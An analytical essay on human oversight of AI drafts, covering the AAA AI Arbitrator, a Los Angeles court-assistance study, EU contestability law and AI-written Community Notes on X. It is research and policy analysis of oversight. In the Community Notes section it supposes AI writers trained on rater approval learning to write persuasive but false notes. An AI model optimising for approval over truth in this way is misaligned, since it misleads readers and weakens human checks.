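An arbitrator who starts from a finished draft award faces the same temptation to defer as the people in these experiments, but her signature can oblige someone to pay. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says its AI Arbitrator leaves the decision with the human arbitrator. Whether it does depends on what she does between receiving the case and signing the award.

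### From filing to award

Suppose a roofing contractor claims $60,000 in unpaid bills. The building's owner wants to deduct $24,000 because the contractor finished the roof six weeks late and the contract charges $4,000 for each week of delay. The contractor replies that the owner's project manager agreed to a later date.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the contractor files the claim online and pays $2,500. The owner has ten business days to accept the AI process. If he refuses, the contractor gets the money back and the case moves to ordinary arbitration.

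The two sides then take turns submitting written arguments, evidence and legal authority, with ten business days for each turn. There is no hearing, and neither the AI system nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions. The system summarises each side's material, and the parties check the summaries.

The AI system also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster. If a party objects on grounds such as bias or lack of diligence, the AAA will remove that arbitrator and have the system choose another. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the arbitrator joins before the system produces its summary of the whole case. The parties comment on this summary too, and the arbitrator reads it with their comments.

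The arbitrator's work starts before the system drafts an award. According to the American Arbitration Association, she edits the system's summaries of the key issues and gives feedback on its analysis of each one. This is a strength of the design, because an arbitrator who corrects the list of issues can change the result before the system has written it. The system then drafts an award with brief reasons, and she may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it.

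If both sides use all their time and nobody files a counterclaim, they have about eight weeks to respond and make their submissions. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments, so the arbitrator has one week to consider those comments, the system's analysis and the draft, though she could read the submissions earlier. After she signs, the parties have ten business days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

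### Scope, savings and missing details

The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The savings figures it advertises are its own, and it says they come from early testing and results.

The AI Arbitrator appears to handle construction disputes but not yet commercial cases. The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) product page still describes the savings for two-party, documents-only construction disputes. The AAA's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) mentions other types of dispute only as a future possibility. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines*, a legal review from September 2026, also describes a construction product.

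The confusion probably comes from a related tool, the Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March for commercial as well as construction disputes. One party uses it alone to get a non-binding simulated decision. The arbitration rules cover any two-party dispute on the AAA's platform, so the association could add commercial cases without rewriting the rules.

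It is much less clear how closely arbitrators review the drafts. The rules require them to be diligent and act in good faith. But neither the rules nor the AAA's FAQ sets a minimum review time, requires arbitrators to read the original documents or provides for a log of what they read. Neither gives figures on how often arbitrators change a draft's outcome. Mondaq reports that in general guidance issued in March 2025, the AAA does tell arbitrators to check AI output against primary sources and keep complete control of the decision.

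The $2,500 fee may also limit the review. It covers both the AAA's administration and the arbitrator's pay, and the rules do not specify the split. If the arbitrator received $1,500 and normally charged $400 an hour, that would cover less than four hours of her time. That might be plenty for a dispute over three invoices, but not for one with hundreds of pages of site records.

### Deciding and endorsing

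A person decides a dispute when the outcome depends on their own assessment of the evidence and arguments. If they accept an outcome that another person or an AI produced, they are endorsing it. Even if they check carefully that the draft is reasonable, they leave the choice between reasonable outcomes to the drafter.

Courts already distinguish between deciding a case and reviewing someone else's decision. When an American appeal court reviews a trial judge's decision for "abuse of discretion", it may uphold a ruling it would not have made. The appeal judges may work hard on the case, but people would still say the trial judge decided it. An arbitrator who asks only whether an AI-drafted award is defensible is acting like the appeal court.

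The American Arbitration Association's own descriptions of its AI tool suggest both that a human decides the dispute and that the AI does. The association tells the public that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". Yet under its rules the parties consent to have the AI system make "a preliminary decision", and its video series describes outcomes that a human has "reviewed, validated, and certified".

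A lawyer's summary by Mayer Brown (2025) quotes an AAA official who described the system as "designed to replicate a human judgment".

In the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties agreed to a human "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the preliminary decision. The February 2026 version added "revising as needed", which brings the description of the human's role slightly closer to deciding the case. The change was more in emphasis than in the arbitrator's powers, since both versions let the arbitrator rewrite the whole draft.

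ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian competitor, describes its process more bluntly. It launched a service for small disputes in which the AI system "reaches a decision" and a human arbitrator confirms that the reasoning is sound. By this description, the arbitrator endorses the AI's decision. A party choosing between the two services would want to know whether the arbitrators' work differs or only the companies' descriptions of it.

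### Three arbitrators, one draft

The AAA has promised that "every award remains the human arbitrator's award". Suppose the AI system drafts an award for the roofing dispute that gives the contractor $36,000, the $60,000 claim minus the full deduction for delay. The draft's main reason is that clause 14 requires a signed amendment to change the completion date, and nobody signed one. It does not mention an email in which the project manager wrote that the end of May would be fine. Three arbitrators, Adler, Brandt and Cole, each receive this draft.

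Adler reads the submissions before she looks at the system's analysis. She finds the email and notes that the contractor should probably get the full $60,000. When she opens the draft, she sees the point about clause 14, which she had missed. She reads the clause, looks for a signed amendment and considers whether the email could count as one. She concludes it could not and signs the draft without changing the result.

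Brandt starts with the draft and works on it for two hours. He rewrites the introduction and corrects the interest. He also finds that storms closed the site for a week, so he cuts the deduction to $20,000 and raises the award to $40,000. But he never sees the email, because the draft does not cite it.

Cole skims the draft for two minutes, thinks it looks sensible and signs.

All three awards are formally the arbitrator's own, because only a human signature makes them binding. If the AAA's statement is read as a claim about who judged the case, it is true of Adler, partly true of Brandt, and false of Cole. Brandt decided what to do about the storms but endorsed the system's answer on the completion date, where much more money was at stake.

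Counting edits would rank Brandt first, because Brandt made the most changes, and would not distinguish Adler from Cole, who issued the same $36,000 award. Time spent on the draft isn't enough to judge a review either. Cole's two minutes would have been fine if Cole had already spent a day on the documents and reached the same result for the same reasons.

Judges have long signed opinions drafted by their clerks, which is a reasonable argument against putting too much weight on who writes the first draft. But a judge often tells the clerk which side should win before the drafting begins. A judge who let the clerk choose the winner and then signed without reading the file would be open to the same criticism as Cole.

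### A record of the arbitrator's reasoning

The most useful evidence would be a short, dated note of the arbitrator's view on each disputed issue, written before she opens the system's analysis. Adler's note would show that she knew about the email and that she changed her mind after reading the draft. That change could be mere deference, so she should add a sentence explaining why clause 14 persuaded her.

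The AAA would also need to keep the original draft and a brief answer to the losing side's best argument on each disputed issue. Brandt would struggle to write such an answer about the completion date without looking for the contractor's evidence. A log of which documents each arbitrator opened would expose Cole, but it is weaker evidence because someone can open a file without reading it.

Such a record could lead arbitrators to write notes for show, make pointless edits or become less willing to change their minds. Losing parties would search the notes for grounds to attack the award. The AAA would probably do better to keep the record confidential and release it only to a court or an independent reviewer. It could still publish totals, such as how often arbitrators changed the winner or the amount awarded.

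After the award, the parties may have only the written reasons to show how the dispute was decided. Under the AAA's rules, they agree not to call the arbitrator to testify, and the association provides only documents that it considers neither privileged nor confidential. These protections are not unusual in arbitration, but the written reasons are ordinarily at least meant to be the arbitrator's own. When AI drafts the ruling, the system could have produced all of them.

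### When AI help makes review better

A study of debt cases in Los Angeles shows that AI can strengthen human review when the reviewer has a definite list of things to check. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the city's Superior Court on the study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A court issues a default judgment for the side that sued when the other side does not respond. The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year, and its attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on each.

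The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys old debts. Four per cent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Another 10 per cent should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32 per cent had errors that the company should have corrected before getting a judgment.

They then built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements. For each one, a language model picks out quotations and tables from the case file, and software confirms that they appear there. The model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" only after this check, with the evidence attached. The reviewer can look at the passage in the original document and makes the final choice.

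The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative improvement of 6 per cent, and took 25.9 per cent less time.

| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Time saved |
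|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and claim filed in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Sum requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

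Only the first three accuracy gains were statistically significant. They concern facts that a reviewer might have to search many pages to find but can confirm quickly once someone points to the right line.

Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid requests, which helps the debt buyers as well as the court. On the first requirement, students with the assistant made about 20 more correct decisions out of 204, but only about two of those came from catching defects that students without it had missed. The clearest benefit to debtors was on the last requirement, where students with the assistant caught about 17 of 18 excessive requests, compared with 11 without it, although they also rejected slightly more valid ones.

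Students using the assistant still showed automation bias. They caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some where unaided students got the answer right. They gained more from following its good advice than they lost from accepting its mistakes.

The results might differ in a real court. The students were new to the work, but they had more time than court staff and a checklist the court does not normally use. Even so, the study is good evidence for this kind of assistance, partly because it compared people with and without AI, rather than AI and an imagined perfect reviewer.

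It is much weaker evidence for AI-drafted awards. With a fixed list of requirements, a missing document shows up as an unmet requirement. The American Arbitration Association says its drafts cite the record too, but citations would not lead a reviewer to an email the draft ignored. A checklist would suit some questions in the roofing case, such as whether the invoices add up. But whether an informal email should excuse a six-week delay is a matter of judgement, and the record may contain no passage that settles it.

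### The right to contest a decision

Only about 6 per cent of defendants respond to debt cases in the Los Angeles court, so a reviewer may be the only person who looks for errors on behalf of the rest. People who do respond can do some of this checking themselves if the decision is contestable, meaning that an affected person can challenge an output and have it reconsidered. European law has several versions of contestability. They would not normally apply to a construction dispute in the United States, but they are useful models.

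Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, a person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

European data protection authorities say an organisation cannot get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the system produces. Their guidance requires meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case about drivers Uber had deactivated after its software flagged them for fraud, finding that the human involvement Uber had shown was little more than symbolic. Cole's two-minute signature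 would be open to the same criticism.

The EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision.

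The court was worried about a gap in protection. The bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it if the score had not counted as a decision. Something similar could happen with draft awards if arbitrators almost always followed the system without understanding why it had recommended ruling for one side. But an arbitrator can test the reasons given in a draft, so it is uncertain whether a court would extend the ruling to draft awards. Article 22 protects only individuals, so it would not cover most construction companies.

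Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a platform may use software to remove a post or suspend an account. But if the user complains, Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not rely solely on automated means. Small companies are generally exempt.

This uses reviewers' time efficiently, since they see only the cases in which somebody objects. It works badly for people who don't know they can complain or have given up, and the Los Angeles figures suggest that this group can be large. A court that reviewed only contested debt judgments would miss almost all the errors the audit found.

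Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. It covers most of the systems listed in Annex III, and applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right may be hard to use before December 2027, when the postponed rules on those systems take effect. An explanation can show a person what to challenge, but it doesn't change the decision by itself.

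The AI Arbitrator gives the parties more chances to object than many automated systems do, but most of them come early. The contractor can correct the system's summaries and object to the arbitrator, but the parties never see the draft. If it failed to account for the email, he would find out only when the award was final.

The AAA could let both parties comment on the draft for a few days before the arbitrator signs. Some California courts similarly publish tentative rulings before a hearing. The contractor would point to the email, and even Cole would then have to deal with it. But the losing side would almost always argue its case again, which would use up some of the time the system saves. Limiting comments to one page, and to evidence or arguments the draft overlooked, might be a fair compromise.

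### Challenging an award for improper delegation

A party who loses an arbitration in the United States can ask a court to cancel the award, but the court will not normally correct mistakes of fact or law. The Federal Arbitration Act allows cancellation on narrow grounds, including corruption, evident bias and arbitrators who "exceeded their powers". The last ground is the obvious one for a complaint that an arbitrator handed the decision to someone else.

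A consumer named LaPaglia made this argument in 2025, after losing an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the video game shop Steam. He petitioned a federal court in California, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write the decision. He cited the award's speed and style, statements in it that allegedly had no basis in the record, and the arbitrator's remark about having used ChatGPT to write a short article. LaPaglia's side had also asked ChatGPT whether a passage looked AI-generated.

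These were one party's allegations, and the evidence was circumstantial. An efficient arbitrator might issue a fast award, and chatbots cannot reliably detect whether a chatbot wrote a text. The petition illustrates how hard it is to prove improper delegation when nobody recorded how the arbitrator reached the decision.

Courts have considered similar complaints about human assistants. Russia argued that a tribunal assistant had written large parts of the Yukos arbitration awards, which ordered it to pay about $50 billion. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 2020, essentially because arbitrators can adopt an assistant's draft as their own. This supports the view that the important question is who made the judgement, even when someone else wrote the words.

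Omer Er, a New York lawyer, expects parties to make the same complaint about the AI Arbitrator. He argues in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report) that the human must be an active editor, not a "passive endorser".

This challenge is harder to win than LaPaglia's because the parties consented to the use of AI. LaPaglia had agreed to arbitration but, by his account, did not know that AI would be involved. Parties who choose the AI Arbitrator agree in advance that an AI system will make a preliminary decision, so they have little basis for objecting that it did.

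But they also agree that a human will review that decision and revise it as needed. If Cole barely read the draft, the contractor's best argument would be that he never received the review he had agreed to. He would have to prove this without Cole's testimony and perhaps without the draft. A record of the review would be equally useful to the contractor if his complaint were justified and to the AAA if it were not.

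### Who answers for a mistake

The American Arbitration Association makes the human arbitrator "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies" before the award goes out. A person should have this duty, but the arbitrator did not choose the training data, design the analysis, or set the fee or the five-day deadline, all of which affect how many deficiencies she will catch.

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone partly from accidents such as the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but because of the automation they had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

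An arbitrator is in a much better position than those pilots because she has days instead of seconds, can rewrite anything, and can turn down the appointment. She should therefore answer for an error that a diligent reading of the file would have revealed. But it would be unfair to blame her for patterns she could not see from one case, or for missing something because the fee and deadline made a proper reading unrealistic.

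| Error in the award | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|
| The draft overlooks an email in the file | The arbitrator, unless the AAA gave her too little time or pay to read the file |
| The draft cites a document that does not exist | The AAA, because software can check this, and the arbitrator if she did not look |
| Drafts regularly allow too little for delay because past awards did | The AAA, which can compare many cases |
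| A party never submitted the crucial document | That party |

Under the rules, neither the AAA nor the arbitrator is liable for anything they do in the case, so "answer for" cannot mean paying compensation. Arbitrators usually have this immunity, and for good reason, since few people would take the job if every loser could sue them. But it makes other forms of accountability more important. The AAA can remove a careless arbitrator from its roster, but someone outside the AAA would need to examine the organization's own part in any errors.

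Responsibility also affects whether people accept an AI system's judgement. Cheng, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication*, asked 12 university students to divide a small budget with help from an AI mediator and then discuss what such systems should do. The students saw the mediator as neutral, partly because it had no stake in the outcome. But when they imagined it giving advice or challenging a team's plans, several doubted it would have the authority to settle anything. One said an AI system should not count as a team member because it cannot take responsibility for what it says.

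The study was small, the conflict was scripted, and the students were discussing roles that the system had not played. Still, the finding suggests why organisations want a human name on an AI-drafted award. The system may seem impartial because it has no stake in the outcome, but a losing party has more reason to accept a ruling from someone who has examined the case and can be held accountable. Cole's signature gives the draft that authority even though Cole has not examined the case.

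## How people review fact-checking notes written by AI

Community Notes spreads the review of each note across many volunteers, so one careless reader cannot let a bad note through, but no volunteer has to check anything. An arbitration award, by contrast, needs only one signature, so an arbitrator can issue an AI-drafted ruling after barely reading it.

### Who writes and who rates

When the programme began in 2021, people wrote and rated all the notes. Since September 2025, developers have been able to connect AI systems that propose notes, but only people can rate notes. A volunteer marks a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X's scoring software uses these ratings to determine whether the note is shown to everyone.

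Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They all work on the programme at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the chatbot Grok. A new AI writer must first submit 50 trial notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links, and at least 98 per cent must pass a check for abuse. In a third check, a model estimates whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion.

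After that, the number of notes an AI writer may submit depends on its hit rate. To calculate this, X takes the number of the writer's recent notes that it has shown, subtracts the number that volunteers judged unhelpful, and divides the result by the total number of recent notes, leaving out those that few people have rated. If X showed 30 of 200 notes and volunteers judged ten unhelpful, the hit rate would be 10 per cent and the writer could submit 50 notes a day. At 20 per cent, it could submit 500. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to propose notes that volunteers will like.

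### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

Under a simple majority vote, the side with more raters would decide which notes appear. The bridging algorithm avoids this by trying to explain every rating with a formula, which Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out as:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
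- i_u is how generous a particular rater is compared with others.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
- i_n is the appeal the note has left once the other terms have explained what they can. This is its helpfulness score.

The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint as a number, based on who has agreed with whom in the past, without any data on the rater's politics. In practice, negative values correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones.

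Suppose ten people rate each of two notes, with "helpful" counting as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. We can keep the arithmetic simple by setting μ to 0.5, treating all raters as equally generous (so i_u is 0), and giving left-leaning raters a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1.

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Helpful overall | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 helpful | 0 of 2 helpful | 80% | −0.5 | 0 |
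| Note B | 4 of 5 helpful | 3 of 5 helpful | 70% | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Note A would win a majority vote, but its helpfulness score is zero because viewpoint completely explains its ratings. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. Viewpoint explains little about Note B's ratings, and the formula only predicts its averages of 0.8 on the left and 0.6 on the right with a helpfulness score of 0.2.

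The formula rewards agreement between people who usually disagree and does not measure whether a note is true. Such agreement is a reasonable sign of fairness, but requiring it can keep accurate notes hidden. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, describes one such case in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). During the Los Angeles mayoral election, an influencer posted screenshots of vote totals as a news agency was updating them, and presented the changes as evidence of fraud. The agency, the state's governor and law enforcement disputed the claim. People and AI systems wrote notes about it, but none got enough agreement to appear.

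DiResta also cites a study of 1.9 million notes in 13 countries. The study found that the system has difficulty surfacing corrections on polarising subjects, and attributed this to the algorithm's design.

### The case for letting AI write the notes

Corrections are slow: in a study of 30,791 health notes, *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that the first note typically came 10.4 hours after the post, and a verdict took another 7.2 hours. Notes slow a post's spread once they are attached, but researchers who studied 237,180 such posts found that notes often arrive after the most viral stage, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026).

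Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, argue that AI writers can speed up the programme without making it less legitimate. In their view, people trust a note because of who evaluated it, regardless of who wrote it. If a diverse group of people judges every note by the same rules, that group remains in charge even when AI writes most of the notes.

They assert the premise about trust without testing it, and other research suggests it is only partly right. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted notes more than generic warning labels because the notes explained what was wrong with the post. If people trust notes partly because of the explanation, the quality of the writing matters as well as the identity of the raters.

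The argument also depends on raters recognising bad notes, keeping up with the volume, having real alternatives to choose from and continuing to volunteer. Li and colleagues name a threat to each condition. AI systems might learn to write persuasive but false notes, or produce more notes than people can rate. Their notes might converge on a bland, inoffensive style, and human writers might lose interest and leave.

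### A field test on X

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested an AI writer on the live platform. Li and Bakker built the writer themselves, and both had also worked on the 2025 argument. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and a second decided whether a note was worthwhile and, if so, wrote it. From November 2025 to January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes. The researchers used 108,169 ratings to compare them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

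X showed 13.07 per cent of the AI notes and 18.02 per cent of the human ones, yet individual raters liked the AI notes more. The last column of the table comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between notes and between raters. Its scale runs from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful".

| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful | AI advantage in the model |
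|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.098 − 0.003 = 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.098 − 0.086 = 0.012 |

Li and Bakker say the AI notes do better across the political spectrum, but the modelled advantage among right-leaning raters is only about an eighth of the advantage among neutral raters. This smaller advantage is about as large as the margin of error on the main estimate, so it could well be zero.

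Another version of their model treats viewpoint as a continuous scale and puts the AI advantage for a rater with viewpoint *f* at 0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*². This falls to zero at about 0.55 on the right but not until about −1.0 on the left, so the model predicts that raters further right than 0.55 would prefer the human notes. The researchers do not explain the difference. Sources may be part of the reason, since the AI notes cited Reuters and the BBC far more often than the human notes, which more often cited posts on X.

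#### Why X showed fewer of the AI notes

Timing seems to explain most of the gap in how many notes appeared. People could write a note as soon as they saw a post, but the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the typical human note had 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the typical AI note.

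The number of ratings matters because the algorithm pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome the pull. Suppose the pull is equivalent to ten extra neutral ratings, and X shows notes that score above 0.3. (Both figures are invented.) Two equally well-liked notes would each score 0.4 without the pull. With it, the note with 51 ratings scores 0.4 × 51/61, or 0.33, and appears, while the note with 22 ratings scores 0.4 × 22/32, or 0.28, and stays hidden.

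To remove this effect, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post and recalculated the scores. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes now scored higher, averaging 0.21 compared with 0.18. The share that would have appeared was also slightly higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Raters slightly prefer AI notes to human ones. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71 per cent of the time. When the ratings differed, they preferred the AI note 54.4 per cent of the time. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X showed almost equal shares of each kind, about 28 and 27 per cent.

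The timing problem has since shrunk. By June 2026, X was offering approved AI writers some posts after a single user had done as little as ask Grok whether the post was true.

### Seven months of public data

R Street drew a more favourable conclusion from the programme's public data. X showed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones, the opposite of the field test result.

The two results are compatible because the studies compared different things. Li and Bakker compared AI notes with human notes on the same posts, and X showed 18 per cent of each. R Street counted every human note, including the many that flag cryptocurrency spam. AI writers work from posts on which users have already asked for help, and human notes also do much better on such posts. The choice of posts may therefore explain much of the AI advantage that R Street found.

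R Street also calculated a "verdict success rate", the share of notes judged helpful among those that got a clear verdict either way. It was 88.8 per cent for AI notes and 68.5 per cent for human ones. But only a fifth of the AI notes and 13 per cent of the human notes had a clear verdict. The measure leaves out notes that few people rated and notes that only one political side liked, so it is weak evidence about the most divisive subjects.

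The institute estimates that if volunteers rated 7,040 neglected AI notes, X would show about 6,193 of them. This assumes that the neglected notes are as good as those that attracted ratings, which is doubtful because the neglected notes may be on posts that few people care about.

When volunteers marked an AI note as unhelpful, they said the post did not need a note 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for human notes. One AI note gave the correct origin of a meme character but did not take into account that the post was a joke. Volunteers were less likely to describe AI notes than human notes as argumentative or speculative.

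R Street, which generally opposes regulation, uses these results to argue that the United States should not copy European rules on content moderation, that Congress should override some state laws on AI, and that platforms should keep their protection from liability for what users post. Its politics are no reason to dismiss its figures, because other researchers can check them against the public data. But the study only compared AI notes with human notes, so it offers little support for choosing between Community Notes and regulated fact-checking.

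In an earlier and smaller analysis reported in the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), volunteers who reached a verdict judged AI notes helpful about as often as human ones. The rate varied widely between AI writers.

### Rated helpful and true

All these comparisons measure whether people rated a note as helpful. None of them checked systematically whether the AI notes were true.

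Volunteer raters do stop some errors. The Columbia Journalism Review found one AI note that assumed Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021 and another that called him a private citizen while he was in office. Raters kept both from appearing. They never approved the mistaken note about the "No Kings" video either, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread publicly. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it and later deleted the post.

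A mistaken note can also go unpublished without anyone having recognised the error. Since February 2026, X has been testing Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note at a user's request and revises it as volunteers rate it and suggest changes. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes one such note on a post with 2.9 million views. It first repeated the misleading claim about the vote count, citing NBC News and Wikipedia, and was later corrected. The mistaken version never won enough agreement to appear, but neither did the accurate notes on the same rumour, so its failure to appear is weak evidence that volunteers had spotted the mistake.

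Research on notes written by people is mixed on how reliably the notes that people approve are accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of 205 notes on COVID-19 to be accurate. Wu and colleagues found more problems when they used an AI model, GPT-4.1, to check 634 health notes that volunteers had rated helpful against the sources each note cited. About a quarter failed, 68 because the sources were irrelevant and 89 because the note misrepresented them.

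The two findings can both be right, because a true note may cite a source that does not support it. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a post claimed that COVID-19 vaccines had given 90 per cent of vaccinated people an irreversible heart condition. The note cited a general page about heart disease that did not mention vaccines. The post was false, but a volunteer who opened the link would have found no evidence of that.

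Wu and colleagues found that volunteers approve notes with poor sourcing, which is worrying. An AI model made the original judgements about sourcing, and two experts checked only the 89 notes judged to misrepresent their sources. Wu and colleagues conclude that volunteers often reward fluent writing over accuracy, but they never measured fluency. Volunteers might instead have approved these notes because they already knew the post was false, or because they never opened the links. The worry about fluency is still plausible, because people were poor at noticing false claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments.

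#### Learning from the raters

Volunteers' ratings also help train AI note writers. Li and colleagues propose "reinforcement learning from community feedback," in which a model learns to predict how raters with different viewpoints would judge a draft. It combines these predictions into an expected helpfulness score, which is used to reward the AI writer during training. SpaceXAI has already trained a version of Grok on Community Notes data to write notes people are likely to find helpful.

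Training an AI writer to win volunteers' approval should make its notes clearer and fairer in tone, but it could also make false notes more convincing. Suppose an AI writer proposes 1,000 notes, of which 100 are false. Volunteers approve 20 per cent of the true notes and 5 per cent of the false ones, so X shows 180 true notes and five false ones. After training, they approve 40 per cent of the true notes and 20 per cent of the false ones, so X shows 360 true notes and 20 false ones.

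If training doubled the share of AI notes that X shows, that would count as a success by the standards of the studies above, even if the proportion of shown notes that are false also rose, say from 2.7 to 5.3 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether training has had this effect on X. To find out, people would have to check a random sample of shown AI notes against their sources, and repeat the check after each major change to the AI writer.

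Mistakes may also become more harmful. In July 2026 Elon Musk announced that X would send a direct message to anyone who had interacted with a post that a note later corrected. If volunteers approved a false note, the message would draw it to the attention of people who might otherwise never have seen it.

### Rater overload and the AI that filters for raters

Volunteers were short of time before AI began writing notes. In Wu and colleagues' sample, which ends in August 2025, 87.9 per cent of health notes never got enough ratings for a verdict. More notes could leave the same volunteers with less time for each one.

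So far, AI notes have used volunteers' time fairly efficiently. R Street found that people gave 304 ratings for each AI note that X showed and 908 for each human-written note that it showed. In June 2026, SpaceXAI's own AI writer, the Community Writer, accounted for 52 per cent of the notes that X showed but received only 22 per cent of the ratings.

It does this by filtering heavily before any volunteer sees a note. The table tracks the posts in the largest feed that X offers to AI writers, from 2 to 29 June 2026.

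| Stage | Posts remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 682,889 |
| A model predicts that a note could win approval | 116,649 |
| An AI writer drafts a note | 76,787 |
| Other models pass the draft and the system submits it | 8,981 |
| Volunteers' ratings lead X to show a note | 946 |

Volunteers saw a Community Writer note on about 1.3 per cent of these posts. Another model then checks the early ratings every minute and deletes notes it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

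Li and colleagues' argument depends on people judging every note. People still decide which of the notes they see will appear, but AI models now decide which of the Community Writer's drafts people see and how long they have to judge them. Most of this filtering is sensible, because a draft with a faulty argument wastes volunteers' time and people can still write a note on any post the system skips.

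The filters also discard some posts that need notes. In the largest feed, the first filter discarded about a quarter of the posts on which X eventually showed a human-written note. People corrected those posts anyway, but the filter probably also discarded similar posts that nobody noticed. The system can't easily learn from these mistakes because volunteers never rate the drafts it rejects. SpaceXAI could submit a small random share of the rejected drafts to see how many of them volunteers approve. Random submission is clearly practical, since the Community Writer already submits a second note on a random tenth of posts when two of its models have each produced a good one.

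R Street would also let AI systems rate notes. Several models would imitate raters with different politics, and their ratings would be labeled and count for less than a person's. Li and colleagues want only people to rate notes, though they would let raters use AI critiques to find a note's weak points. Their position is better for now, because an AI rater trained on past ratings would tend to repeat volunteers' mistakes, including their tolerance of poor sources, yet its ratings would look like independent support.

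### Similar notes and fewer writers

There is less evidence on the other two risks. No study has measured whether notes are becoming more alike in style, but the quota seems to narrow their subjects. DiResta runs an AI writer that specialises in elections and approves each note herself before submitting it. Because notes on disputed political claims rarely win agreement, she had it write about health as well to raise its output. Notes on harmless questions, such as what causes body odour, did well, but notes explaining that ivermectin does not cure cancer got a hostile reception.

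People were still writing notes in March 2026. In R Street's data, they wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 a month throughout the period, even as AI output grew. But all AI writers together produced only 12.7 per cent of notes that March, and by June the Community Writer alone produced 41 per cent. A share that large could affect volunteers quite differently.

Miller and colleagues report that 42 per cent of posts with a shown note had notes only from AI. They take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and thought it was good enough. Some volunteers probably did, but others may have missed the post or given up competing with software that often writes a note first. Another 30 per cent of posts with a shown note had notes only from people, so the programme would lose a good deal without human writers.

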